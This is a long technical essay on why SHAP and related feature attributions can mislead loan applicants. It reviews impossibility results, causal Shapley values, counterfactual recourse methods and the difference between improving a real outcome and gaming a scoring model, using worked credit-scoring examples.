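The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must contain at least one case, such as a past applicant, outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. The class of models must also contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and follow two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks, a common type of neural network made of linear pieces, satisfy this second assumption. The theorem does not apply to linear models because they do not satisfy it.

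The same result holds for deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, for instance whether a model that diagnoses disease from X-rays relies on a watermark in the image. It also holds however small the neighbourhood is, because the attribution still depends on the distant baseline. For small enough changes, the gradient (the slope of f at the applicant's input) gives the correct answer for every model that has a gradient.

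Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a simple family of models, because a worst case does not show how often the sign of an attribution misleads. The models are f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a follows a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, an applicant at x = 1, and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 3/4, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 1/2. The attribution is (a − 1) − 3a/4 = a/4 − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The signs disagree when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

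Bilodeau and colleagues state that the sign is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time if the baseline average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1. That condition is not sufficient. For n = 2, if every baseline case had x = 0.8, the average would be 0.64, but the sign would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The bounds hold if the baseline has mean 0.

### Testing the sign on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory cannot rule out the possibility that training happens to produce only models for which SHAP does better. They therefore ran experiments on five tabular data sets (wines, credit approvals, chess positions, bacterial proteins and abalone ages) and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained each network's predictions for the same 20 test cases. The credit networks were about 80%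 accurate.

To find out whether raising a feature would help, they made 20 copies of a case, moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies. Then, using the attribution alone, they predicted that raising the feature would help if the attribution exceeded a threshold, and repeated this with 40 thresholds. In a second task, they used the size of the attribution to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

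SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients at nearby inputs) and LIME, all local methods, did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The result for the direction of change is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because the guessing rule ignored whether a feature's value was above or below its mean. In a linear model the SHAP value is β(x − μ), so a feature that raises the score gets a negative SHAP value for everyone below its mean. The rule would be wrong about many of these people, even though dividing the SHAP value by (x − μ) would recover the coefficient exactly. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum instead of its mean. This fits the explanation,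 because nobody is below the minimum and so the sign would be right in a linear model.

The experiments therefore show that the raw SHAP value is a poor guide to the direction of a useful change. They do not show whether a reader who also used the applicant's feature values could judge that direction better for trained networks, although the theorem rules out a guarantee.

The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This takes little computation when features are checked one at a time. Checking ten features with 20 copies each takes 200 runs of the model, while the SHAP estimates in the tabular experiments combined 100 background cases with 500 sets of features, which can mean 50,000 runs for a single case.

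Questions about many features at once take more runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect a relevant response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A refused applicant usually cannot run the bank's model, so this advice is for the bank or an auditor with access.

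### Why similar applicants may need opposite advice

A bank could replace SHAP with a method whose numbers are designed to help applicants change the decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, in general, no such method can also be robust, meaning that small changes in an applicant's data cause only small changes in the numbers.

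An applicant can reach inputs that lie within a distance δ of her own and respect constraints, such as that her age cannot fall. Some of these inputs may satisfy her, for example by raising her score by at least τ. An attribution can be treated as a direction in which to move, so a positive number means "raise this feature" and a negative one means "lower it". An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a satisfactory input is within reach, the attribution points straight at one, regardless of the attribution's length. If no input within reach would satisfy her, the attribution may be anything.

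The method is robust if the attribution changes continuously with the input, so that a tiny difference between two applicants never leads to an abrupt difference in their advice. A bank can easily achieve recourse sensitivity alone by always pointing to the nearest satisfactory input, or robustness alone by giving everybody the same numbers.

The conflict arises even with one feature. Let f(x) = x², and suppose people want to raise the output by at least 3 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right by 2 changes the output by (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4, which is at least 3 if x ≥ −1/4. Similarly, moving left works if x ≤ 1/4. The attribution must therefore be negative when x < −1/4 and positive when x > 1/4. Between these points either direction works, but the attribution cannot be 0, because 0 gives no direction. A continuous function cannot go from negative to positive without being 0 somewhere,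 so no continuous attribution for this model can always give a direction that works.

SHAP fails on recourse for the model f(x) = x². If the average of x² is 1, the SHAP value is x² − 1, which changes smoothly with x. At x = −2 the value is +3. A person who wants a higher output and reads the positive sign as advice to raise x would be misled, because every reachable increase would lower the output.

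Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable way of measuring what people want, some continuous model creates the same conflict. They expect it in most non-trivial models, because it arises whenever people on one side need to go left, people on the other need to go right, and the two regions partly overlap. Roughly, a solution in one dimension exists only if the bank can keep the group it sends left from touching the group it sends right.

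They also tried popular methods on a website that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient and one version of LIME correctly indicated that the background should be darker relative to the person, but SHAP did not. For another, all the methods, including SHAP, gave every part of the picture nearly the same value, so following them would have left the contrast unchanged.

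If a bank has to choose, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, since the purpose of recourse is to help the applicant. They also describe conditions under which a bank doesn't have to choose. If the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, pointing to the nearest approved input is both robust and recourse sensitive. A linear model with an approval threshold satisfies this condition. A bank could also explain its decision using more abstract features in which the model is linear.

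Their other proposal is to give the applicant several directions, or all of them. In the x² example, people near 0 would hear that they can go either way, and people further out would hear only one option. The set of options can then change more gradually than a single recommendation, which has to switch from left to right at some point.

None of these conditions ensures that SHAP values show which way to change the features. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and both features average 0. An applicant at (−1, −1) has SHAP values (−1, −1), and moving in that direction lowers her score. This happens even though the model is linear and the attribution (1, 1) would be both robust and recourse sensitive for everyone.

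### How many models an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution can answer a particular question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation substantially narrows down the possible models.

Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank's model belongs to some class, such as decision trees of any depth. Once she learns her score, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different one. Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it lets her rule out at least one more model, and informative if it makes the remaining class less complex. An explanation that only repeats her score is faithful to the model but trivial, because it rules out no more models.

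They measure complexity by how well a class can fit random labels. Draw n cases x₁, …, xₙ, toss a coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class F that agrees best with the labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average agreement over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here "sup" is the highest value that functions in the class can reach or approach. A class that can fit almost any labels has high complexity. An explanation is informative if the models that match both the applicant's score and her explanation have, as a class, strictly lower complexity than all the models that match her score.

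For trees of unlimited depth, SHAP explanations under the marginal rule are never informative in this sense. The SHAP values depend on the average output and on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can isolate any sample of other people in leaves so small that they avoid all those inputs and hardly affect the average. Fixing the SHAP values therefore doesn't reduce the tree's ability to fit random labels. A fixed maximum depth limits the number of leaves, and SHAP explanations then become informative once the sample is large enough.

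Whether SHAP values are informative also depends on how the features are related. In one example, two features are always equal, the average output is known, and the model is constant within each cell of a grid. The developer can then change the SHAP values without changing anyone's prediction, as with the duplicated guarantor column, so the explanation is uninformative. Gradients are also uninformative if the applicant knows only that the model is differentiable.

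Günther and colleagues conclude that, without further assurances, nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations of single predictions, and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy the EU's AI Act. The first claim goes further than their definition allows. By efficiency, the SHAP values sum to the score minus the model's average output, so the applicant can calculate that average exactly, even for the deepest trees. A gradient gives her the model's exact slope at her own input. Both are facts about the model, though neither reduces its Rademacher complexity.

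A positive result does not guarantee that SHAP values are useful either. In the proof for shallow trees, the SHAP values rule out models by revealing the average output, but an applicant cannot work out from the average score which feature to change. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

As a remedy, they propose that the developer disclose more, for instance that the model is a shallow tree, or that explanations hardly change within a stated distance of the applicant. They prove that the second kind of disclosure makes gradients informative if the model's steepness is also limited, but they have not proved the same for SHAP.

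### Are trained models so awkward?

All these proofs allow the model to be any member of a large class, but training does not pick models at random. It would be odd for training to produce Model A, whose score rises with the requested amount up to $45,000 and then falls sharply, from applicants who only asked for $40,000 or $60,000. If most trained models behave more simply, SHAP may mislead less often than the theorems suggest.

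This is a good reason not to read Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as an error rate, and their experiments leave the real rate uncertain. But a bank that relies on the reply needs evidence that its own model is simple. SHAP values do not provide it, because Models A and B agree on every past applicant and so have the same SHAP values for all of them.

Requiring the model's output to change gradually does not make SHAP values reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds under a limit on how fast the output may change, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model that satisfies such a limit but has SHAP scores that are misleading about which features matter.

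The theorem's assumptions are also open to dispute. It covers features with a continuous range of values, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but it does not cover yes/no features. Yet one of their main illustrations concerns what would happen if a rule for admitting patients to cancer trials were dropped, and whether a rule applies is a yes/no feature. They quote Liu and colleagues, who in 2021 took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

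Dropping a rule can change the measured risk even if the rule's Shapley value is 0. Suppose each of two rules alone would raise the risk by 0.1, but both together leave it unchanged. Each rule then adds 0.1 if it enters first and −0.1 if it enters second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. Yet if both rules are in place, dropping either one would raise the risk by 0.1.

Decision trees also fall outside the theorem as stated, because their outputs change in steps, but the loan-size example needs only small changes to cover them. Two trees could both score 50 at $40,000 and 30 at $60,000, while one scores 55 at $45,000 and the other scores 45. The SHAP value at $40,000 would again be +10 for both.

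Additive models are the clearest case where SHAP values give the effect of a change. Subtracting one person's SHAP value for a feature from another's gives exactly how much the model's output would change if the feature moved from the first person's value to the second's. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) shows that under the marginal rule this holds even if the features depend on one another.

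Günther and colleagues nevertheless prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. The two results are compatible. One explanation gives the height of each curve at a single point, and a curve that may jump anywhere could have any height elsewhere. A plot of many people's SHAP values shows each curve at the feature values those people have, but a reader can fill in the gaps only by assuming that the curve does not change abruptly between them.

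Bordt and von Luxburg extend the method to models with interactions. Their n-Shapley values assign numbers to groups of up to n features, and they recover the model's components if no interaction involves more than n features. But a random forest they examined, which predicted people's incomes from ten features, relied on interactions among many features at once. A complete explanation of such a model can require a number for each of the 1,023 possible groups of features.

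Their analysis also gives users a way to spot interactions between features. In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value under the marginal rule depends only on that feature, so people with the same income get the same SHAP value for income. If their values differ, the model contains interactions, and the effect of a change may differ from one person to another. Finding no such differences is some evidence against interactions but doesn't rule them out, because the data may lack the combinations of feature values that would reveal one.

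### Inferences that survive

For any model, a non-zero SHAP value under the marginal or single-baseline rule proves that the model uses the feature, because a dummy feature would get 0. Changing the feature must therefore change the output for some combination of the other features' values, but not necessarily for the applicant's own, as the irrelevant features with non-zero SHAP values showed.

With a single reference applicant, the sum of the SHAP values also shows how much an applicant's score would change if she matched the reference in every feature. Suppose a refused applicant scores 38, the reference scores 50, and the SHAP values are −7 for her debts and −5 for her late payments. Matching the reference in every feature would raise her score by exactly 12. If only her debts changed to match, her score could rise by more or less than 7, or even fall. When the two applicants differ in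 just one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the exact effect of the difference.

To predict the effect of changing one feature among several, she needs to know something about the form of the model:

- If the model is linear, her SHAP value under the marginal rule and the feature's average are enough to recover the coefficient, unless her own value equals the average.
- If the model is additive, she needs the SHAP value of someone who already has the feature value she is considering, or a plot that covers it.
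- If the model has only pairwise interactions, she needs the values for pairs as well, both at her present input and at the changed one.

She must also know which value function and baseline the bank used, because these calculations would fail with the conditional rule if the features were dependent.

For other models, the bank can use SHAP values to decide which changes to examine first, but it should run the model on the changed record before recommending any. If it tells an applicant that reducing her debts by $5,000 would raise her score by 7 points, it should get the 7 from that run, not from the SHAP value.

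## Changing the prediction and changing the outcome

Changing one entry in a record and rerunning the model gives the new score only for the case where every other entry stays the same. Real changes often affect several entries. An applicant who finishes a degree may also earn more, which would change both the qualification and the income in her file. Her score can also improve without her becoming more likely to repay.

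Suppose a bank records each applicant's education, income and account type, which is 1 for a premium account and 0 for a basic one. One more unit of education raises a person's income by one unit. The bank calculates

score = 2 × income + 3 × account type.

The amount a person can really repay depends only on income, rising by one unit for each unit of income. The formula doesn't use education, so education's marginal SHAP value is 0 for everybody. But one more unit of education would raise an applicant's income by 1 and therefore her score by 2. Switching to a premium account would raise her score by 3 without changing the amount she can repay.

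### Adding causes to the Shapley value

The Shapley formula averages what a feature adds to v over all orders of entry. Causal knowledge can therefore change either v or the weights of the orders. *Causal Shapley Values* changes v:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues used "do" to mean changing entries in a file, but here it means changing the person's real features. If education is known and income is absent, income takes the values that that level of education would produce.

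Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function and change the weights:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) [v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it)]

The sum runs over the orders of entry π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives all orders the same weight. Frye and colleagues' main version gives no weight to orders in which an effect enters before its known cause, and equal weight to the rest. The resulting values satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues give up symmetry on purpose, because if one feature completely determines another, a user may want to give all the credit to the cause.

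Suppose an applicant has a basic account, and her education is one unit below average and her income two units below. Education and income are measured from their averages, and she is compared with premium customers who are average on both. She scores −4 and they score 3, so the gap is −7. Account type is unrelated to the other features.

If education enters before income, it lowers the expected score by 2, because people with her education earn one unit less than average. Her income then lowers it by another 2. If income enters first, it accounts for all 4 points and education adds nothing. The causal Shapley values average the two cases, while the asymmetric values use only the one where education enters first.

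| | Education | Income | Account type | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP value | 0 | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Causal Shapley value | −1 | −3 | −3 | −7 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | −2 | −2 | −3 | −7 |
| Gain in score from closing this gap alone | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gain in repayment from closing this gap alone | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The marginal values match the effect of more income but not of more education. The asymmetric values match only the effect of more education, and the causal values match neither. No attribution could match all three gains in score, because the gains add up to 9 and efficiency requires a total of 7. The difference is the 2 points that education adds through income, which are counted in both gains. All three methods count the basic account as 3 points against her, although it has no effect on repayment.

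*Causal Shapley Values* defends averaging over both feature orders partly because asymmetric values can be unstable. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes/no features is on. When the output is 1, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If a user declares that one feature precedes the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for the earlier feature and 1/2 for the later one, even if the earlier feature has no effect on the later one. The causal values stay at 1/4.

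### The knowledge each method needs

Frye and colleagues' method needs only a partial order, such as "age comes before education", and works even if the order of only one pair of features is known. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software that computes both kinds of Shapley value, causal Shapley values also require the user to specify whether features in the same position in the order are confounded, meaning that a hidden common cause links them.

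This choice can change the result even when the data stay the same. Suppose education and income rise together only because wealthy parents help with both. Then education has no effect on income, and its causal Shapley value is 0 instead of −1. The asymmetric method cannot represent this case. If the user treats the two features symmetrically, the method gives education −1, as the ordinary conditional rule does.

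A user can put the variables in the correct order, with education before income, and still get the wrong number. If talent raises both education and income, and education also raises income, then comparing people with different levels of education overstates how much education raises income.

Both papers apply their methods to real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000, and put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The asymmetric value could help someone contest the model, since the small ordinary value might suggest that sex hardly matters.

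*Causal Shapley Values* examines predictions of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., for an October day and a December day, both at about 13°C. The marginal Shapley values were almost identical for the two predictions, with temperature receiving most of the credit. With causal Shapley values, the season also received credit, which distinguished the cool autumn day from the mild winter one. This seems a more natural explanation, but there was no known correct attribution to compare it with.

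### Credit for causal links

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, avoid the conflict between 7 and 9 by giving credit to the links between features instead of to the features. For our applicant, the links would receive:

| Link | Credit |
|---|---|
| Education → income | −2 |
| Other influences → income | −2 |
| Income → score | −4 |
| Account type → score | −3 |

Income accounts for 4 of the 7 missing points, and 2 of those 4 come from education through its effect on income. The credit entering income equals the credit leaving it. The links into the score add up to −7, and so do the links from the original sources, if we count account type as one of them. The method can therefore show direct and indirect effects without counting either twice in the same total.

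Wang and colleagues compared explanation methods using a model that predicted survival and survey records of 9,932 people. In one example, which compared a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old, conditional SHAP values made the greater age look protective. One reason was that the 40-year-old's magnesium level was typical of somebody older, so when magnesium was added before age, adding the person's actual age lowered the predicted risk. The marginal and asymmetric values both showed the greater age as increasing the risk.

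With linear models, Shapley Flow recovered every direct and indirect effect without error, while each of the other methods tested got at least one kind of effect wrong. But the test defines indirect effects by a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which, that the researchers supplied. They call their graph for the survey an oversimplification based on their limited understanding. The test shows that Shapley Flow represents the graph correctly, which is useful only if the graph is right. Shapley Flow also requires a complete graph, whereas the asymmetric method can use a partial one.

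### Recourse through interventions

Credit for past differences is an indirect way to find out what to do next. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, search for the action itself. A search without a causal model looks for a nearby record that the bank would approve. Karimi and colleagues instead look for the cheapest set of actions A whose consequences would change the decision:

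minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here h is the bank's decision, x is the applicant's present record and x_A is her record after the actions have had their effects.

To calculate x_A, suppose that our applicant needs a score of −1 and is considering more education:

1. Use her record to work out her other circumstances. Her education predicts an income of −1 and she earns −2, so something else lowers her income by 1.
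2. Set education to its new value, 0.5, and leave those circumstances alone.
3. Work out the consequences. Her income becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and her score becomes −1, so the bank approves her.

In Karimi and colleagues' example, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The nearest approved records have either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salaries, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. By the paper's measure, which divides each change by the feature's range, the raise is about half as large a change as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

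Side effects can also make a recommendation fail. Moving a rice field uphill might raise its predicted yield if temperature stayed the same, but higher ground is colder, so the prediction might not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features listed in a counterfactual explanation produces exactly the record it describes only if those features don't affect other features.

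They also separate features that can change from features that a person can change directly. A credit score can rise after someone saves more, but nobody can set it directly. A search that excludes every feature outside a person's direct control would miss such changes.

On German credit data, they compared their recommendations with those of earlier methods for 50 people whom the model had classed as risky. The earlier methods' recommendations required 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. These figures depend on the assumed graph, on linear equations fitted to the data, and on the formula used to measure effort. For one man, the formula rated waiting a year and asking for $800 less as easier than waiting six years. That is reasonable, but nobody asked applicants what they would find easy.

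### Improving or gaming the score

Karimi and colleagues' method would still recommend a premium account to our applicant if that were the easiest way to gain 3 points. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a favourable decision "acceptance" and a favourable change in the real outcome "improvement". An action that achieves acceptance without improvement games the model.

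Our bank could prevent this by training a better model, since account type adds nothing to the prediction once income is known. A better model does not always solve the problem. In König and colleagues' example, a hospital predicts whether visitors have Covid, partly from their symptoms. Even the best possible predictor would use symptoms, because infection causes them. A visitor who takes cough drops can lower the predicted risk without becoming any less infectious. The hospital could ignore symptoms, but its predictions would get worse.

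König and colleagues therefore change the recommendation. For an action a and an applicant with features x, they define the improvement confidence as

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x),

where Y = 1 is the favourable real outcome, such as repayment. They then choose the cheapest action for which γ(a) reaches a required level, such as 0.95. If every action has a cost, this method recommends only changes to causes of Y. It could suggest education to our applicant but never a premium account.

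The individual version needs the full causal model, including the equations. A second version needs only the causal graph, provided there are no hidden common causes. This version estimates the average effect among people who match the applicant on every feature that the action does not change, so it is less accurate for her in particular.

Improvement does not guarantee acceptance if the bank keeps a bad model. Suppose our applicant can repay the loan once her income reaches −1. One more unit of education would achieve that, but her score would be −2 and the bank would still refuse her. König and colleagues don't want to withhold such advice just because the model fails to recognise the improvement. They want the bank to use a predictor that stays accurate after people act. If its expected score then equals γ, and the bank approves scores above a threshold t, the probability of acceptance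 is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 90%.

The researchers compared the three kinds of recommendation on four artificial or partly artificial data sets. One represented an employer predicting applicants' programming skill. Counterfactual explanations and Karimi's method recommended only changes to an applicant's GitHub profile, such as adding more commits, while the improvement-focused method recommended a degree or more experience. Wherever gaming was possible and took little effort, the first two methods produced almost no improvement. Their recommendations also often failed when the researchers refitted the model to the same data, whereas the improvement-focused ones were hardly affected. The researchers assumed throughout that the causal knowledge was correct.

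The improvement-focused recommendations also take more effort to carry out. An applicant who needs a loan this month may reasonably prefer opening the premium account to earning a degree. König and colleagues reply that a bank that promises to honour advice to open the account commits itself to misclassifying people, and that without a promise the applicant may follow the advice and still be refused under the next model. They accept that gaming can be justified if a model serves a morally questionable purpose. They also recommend giving a different explanation to someone who wants to contest a decision.

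### When the bank retrains its model

If every applicant switched to a premium account, account type would no longer distinguish applicants, and a bank that retrained its model on their later repayments would have no reason to keep rewarding premium accounts. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study this cycle in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. They fit a linear model, calculate the action it makes most worthwhile, use a causal graph to predict how people's features and outcomes would change, and refit the model to the changed data. They repeat this until the model stops changing, which it does if people's responses are not too strong.

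Avasarala and colleagues ran one of their two tests on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. An ordinary model, trained without allowing for people's responses, performed worse relative to the stable model as those responses grew stronger. They conclude that allowing for causal responses reduces the incentive to game a model, but this comparison measures prediction error. Much of the test is also simulated. They chose the causal graph, estimated the strength of its links by regression, and generated the outcome scores with a fitted model. No client received or followed any advice, so the test does not show whether the advice would make anyone more likely to repay.

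König and colleagues point out that researchers need simulations to know an individual's true counterfactual, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a degree. A bank could still measure an average effect, for example by offering free financial training to a random half of refused applicants and comparing the two groups' later repayment.

### Who should supply the causal knowledge

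Janzing and colleagues want the explanation to describe only the model, so a reader who wants to act on it has to supply the causal knowledge herself. An error in a causal graph then can't affect the explanation. The bank can check that its model gives 2 points per unit of income, but it may know little about how education affects incomes. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of their own method, and they want a subject expert to verify those relationships first.

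The argument for putting causes into the explanation is that most applicants cannot work out the effects of a change themselves. Our applicant would have to know both the bank's formula and how education affects income, and a SHAP value of 0 for education gives her no hint that the second fact matters. Wang and colleagues add that leaving out the causal graph is also an assumption, because people who read marginal values as the effects of real changes are assuming that no feature affects another. König and colleagues go further, arguing that guiding action requires causal knowledge.

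Like Chen and colleagues, Watson (2022) thinks in *Rational Shapley Values* that the right rule depends on the question, and he includes the causal rule among the options. He distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the system around it, where changing one feature may affect others. This resolves the dispute over which number is correct, but leaves open who has to find the causes when an applicant asks for advice. A bank that tells her to study is making a claim about the world and should have evidence for it, whichever attribution it uses.

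That evidence is often missing. König and colleagues write that causal graphs are rarely available and that hidden common causes are hard to test for. Frye and colleagues note that data sets can have hundreds or thousands of features, and that methods for discovering a graph from data vary greatly in performance. According to the survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), recourse provably cannot be guaranteed without the full causal model, although a probabilistic method can make it likely with the graph alone.

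A bank with partial knowledge can at least separate what it can verify from what it estimates. It could tell our applicant that each unit of income adds 2 points to her score, which it can verify by running the model. It could also tell her that education may raise her income, but it should present this as an estimate and give the source. If she rejects the estimate, for example because her trade does not reward degrees, she can still use the fact about the score.

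## Explanations that recommend a change

If a bank tells a loan applicant how many points each unit of income adds to her score, she still has to work out which changes would get her the loan. Some researchers think the explanation should identify those changes. They search for a change that would reverse the decision, and some combine this search with Shapley values.

### The nearest approved input

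In 2018 Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining a decision by the smallest change to a person's record that would have produced the outcome she wanted. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind of answer the EU's Court of Justice later had in mind when it mentioned variations in a person's data. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, restate the problem as finding the input x′ that minimises

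ℓ(h(x′), Y′) + C × θ(x′, x)

Here h is the model, x is the person's present record and Y′ is the range of predictions she would accept. The loss ℓ is 0 if the new prediction falls in that range, and otherwise measures how far it misses. The function θ measures the distance between the present record and the changed one, and C > 0 sets the weight given to that distance. If C is too large, the solution may miss the target. Suppose an applicant needs 10 more points, and each point requires a move of one unit. With C = 2, each unit reduces the loss by 1 but adds 2 for distance, so the solution is to change nothing.

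The earlier model gives half a point for every thousand dollars of income and takes off three points for every late payment. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and two late payments scores 14, and the bank requires 20. She would reach 20 with another $12,000 of income or with no late payments. Depending on how θ weighs dollars against payments, the nearest approved record may be the one with no late payments, which she can't act on if she really did pay late.

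### A search over possible actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search over actions instead of records. An action a is a list of changes, one per feature, and the problem is to

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x),

where +1 means approval and A(x) contains the actions open to this person. A feature that she cannot change, such as her age, has 0 as its only permitted change. Some features can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a PhD but not lose one. Others move in whole steps, so nobody has to cancel half a credit card.

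For linear models, Ustun and colleagues solve this problem with an integer-programming solver, software that searches over discrete choices. In their experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that no permitted action would work. A counterfactual search that finds no action does not prove that none exists, because it may have missed one. In the example, if the applicant could raise her income by at most $10,000 and her late payments stayed on file permanently, the solver would show that no permitted action would get her approved by this bank.

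A model can therefore be completely transparent and still leave a person with no way to change its decision. Ustun and colleagues tested how often this happens with logistic regressions trained on 30,000 credit card clients. They varied a setting that limits how many features the model uses. Using fewer features hardly affected accuracy, but it left some people without recourse, because the simpler models dropped features that people could change. The obstacle was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, so Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults, so that an old default eventually stops counting.

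They measure the size of a change in percentiles, so moving someone from the median income to the 60th percentile counts as 0.10. In another experiment, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data. Among young adults refused by the resulting model, the median person had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

The applicant receives a "flipset", a list of actions, any one of which would reverse the decision. Ustun and colleagues build it by finding the easiest action, ruling out that combination of features, and searching again. In their hypothetical example, one option is to go from five credit cards to three, and another is to cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000. They point out that these actions are not the principal reasons for the refusal, so a flipset would supplement the American notice of reasons, not replace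 it.

The lists are only as sensible as the model and the permitted actions. Under the model trained on all ages, one option for a 28-year-old included falling 60 to 89 days behind on a payment. The model evidently scored this in the applicant's favour, and no constraint ruled it out.

### Approved neighbours as references

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, keep SHAP's format but choose the reference cases differently. Their method, CF-SHAP, takes values for absent features only from a set of counterfactual cases found for the applicant. In their tests, these were the 100 most similar people in the training data who had received the opposite decision. The attributions therefore divide the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of similar people whom the bank approved. Sudjianto and Burakov's "similar references" follow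 the same idea.

The method also returns a direction for each feature:

τᵢ = sign(average of X′ᵢ − xᵢ)

Here X′ᵢ is the value of feature i in one of the counterfactual cases. The direction is +1 if the approved neighbours have higher values than the applicant on average, and −1 if they have lower ones. This helps because SHAP values alone don't show which way a feature should change. In the model 2 − (x − 1)², people at 0 and 2 had the same SHAP value, although the first should move up and the second down. If the counterfactual cases lie near the peak at 1, their directions are +1 and −1 respectively.

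But averaging over an applicant's neighbours loses some information that could help her. Suppose she has neither a job nor a guarantor. One bank would approve her if she had either, and another only if she had both. At the first bank, suppose half of her nearest approved neighbours have only a job and the other half have only a guarantor. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

| | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
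|---|---|---|
| Approved references (job, guarantor) | (1,0) and (0,1) | (1,1) |
| Attribution to the missing job | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Attribution to the missing guarantor | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Directions | up, up | up, up |

CF-SHAP gives her the same explanation at both banks, although a single change would be enough at the first. A flipset would list two separate options for the first bank and one combined option for the second.

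Albini and colleagues tested their method, CF-SHAP, on data about home-equity loans, LendingClub loans and wine ratings. They simulated people who changed only the few features with the highest attributions, in the stated directions, until the decision flipped, and measured the total shift in percentiles. On all three data sets, CF-SHAP led to a smaller shift more often than SHAP with any of three standard reference groups, and its advantage tended to grow when people could change more features.

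Part of that advantage may come from the directions rather than the attributions. CF-SHAP gave each person their own directions, while the competing methods gave everyone the same direction for each feature, based on that feature's correlation with the outcome. Running ordinary SHAP with the personal directions would have separated the two effects. Albini and colleagues also chose the rules that the simulated people followed, and they do not claim to know how real applicants would react.

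### Explanations that depend on preferences

Two applicants with identical records may want different advice. In an example from Watson, either more education or more savings would improve both applicants' scores, and the two options would take the same time and money, but one applicant wants to go back to school and the other would rather save. SHAP and CF-SHAP would give them the same explanation. Watson's rational Shapley values can differ between them, because each applicant's beliefs and preferences determine the reference group.

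The user, or an analyst acting for her, proposes several candidate groups. For each group they specify the contrasting outcome, the features on which its members should resemble her, and how the other features may vary. The program then computes the attributions φ for each group and the reward

r = E[u(a*, h) | φ].

Here u(a, h) is how much she values taking action a if h is true, and a* is the best action given what she believes after seeing φ. The chosen explanation has the highest expected reward. Watson proves that, if some case fits the user's requirements, this is the only additive attribution that satisfies Shapley's four axioms and a fifth, rationality, which requires the explanation to maximise expected reward.

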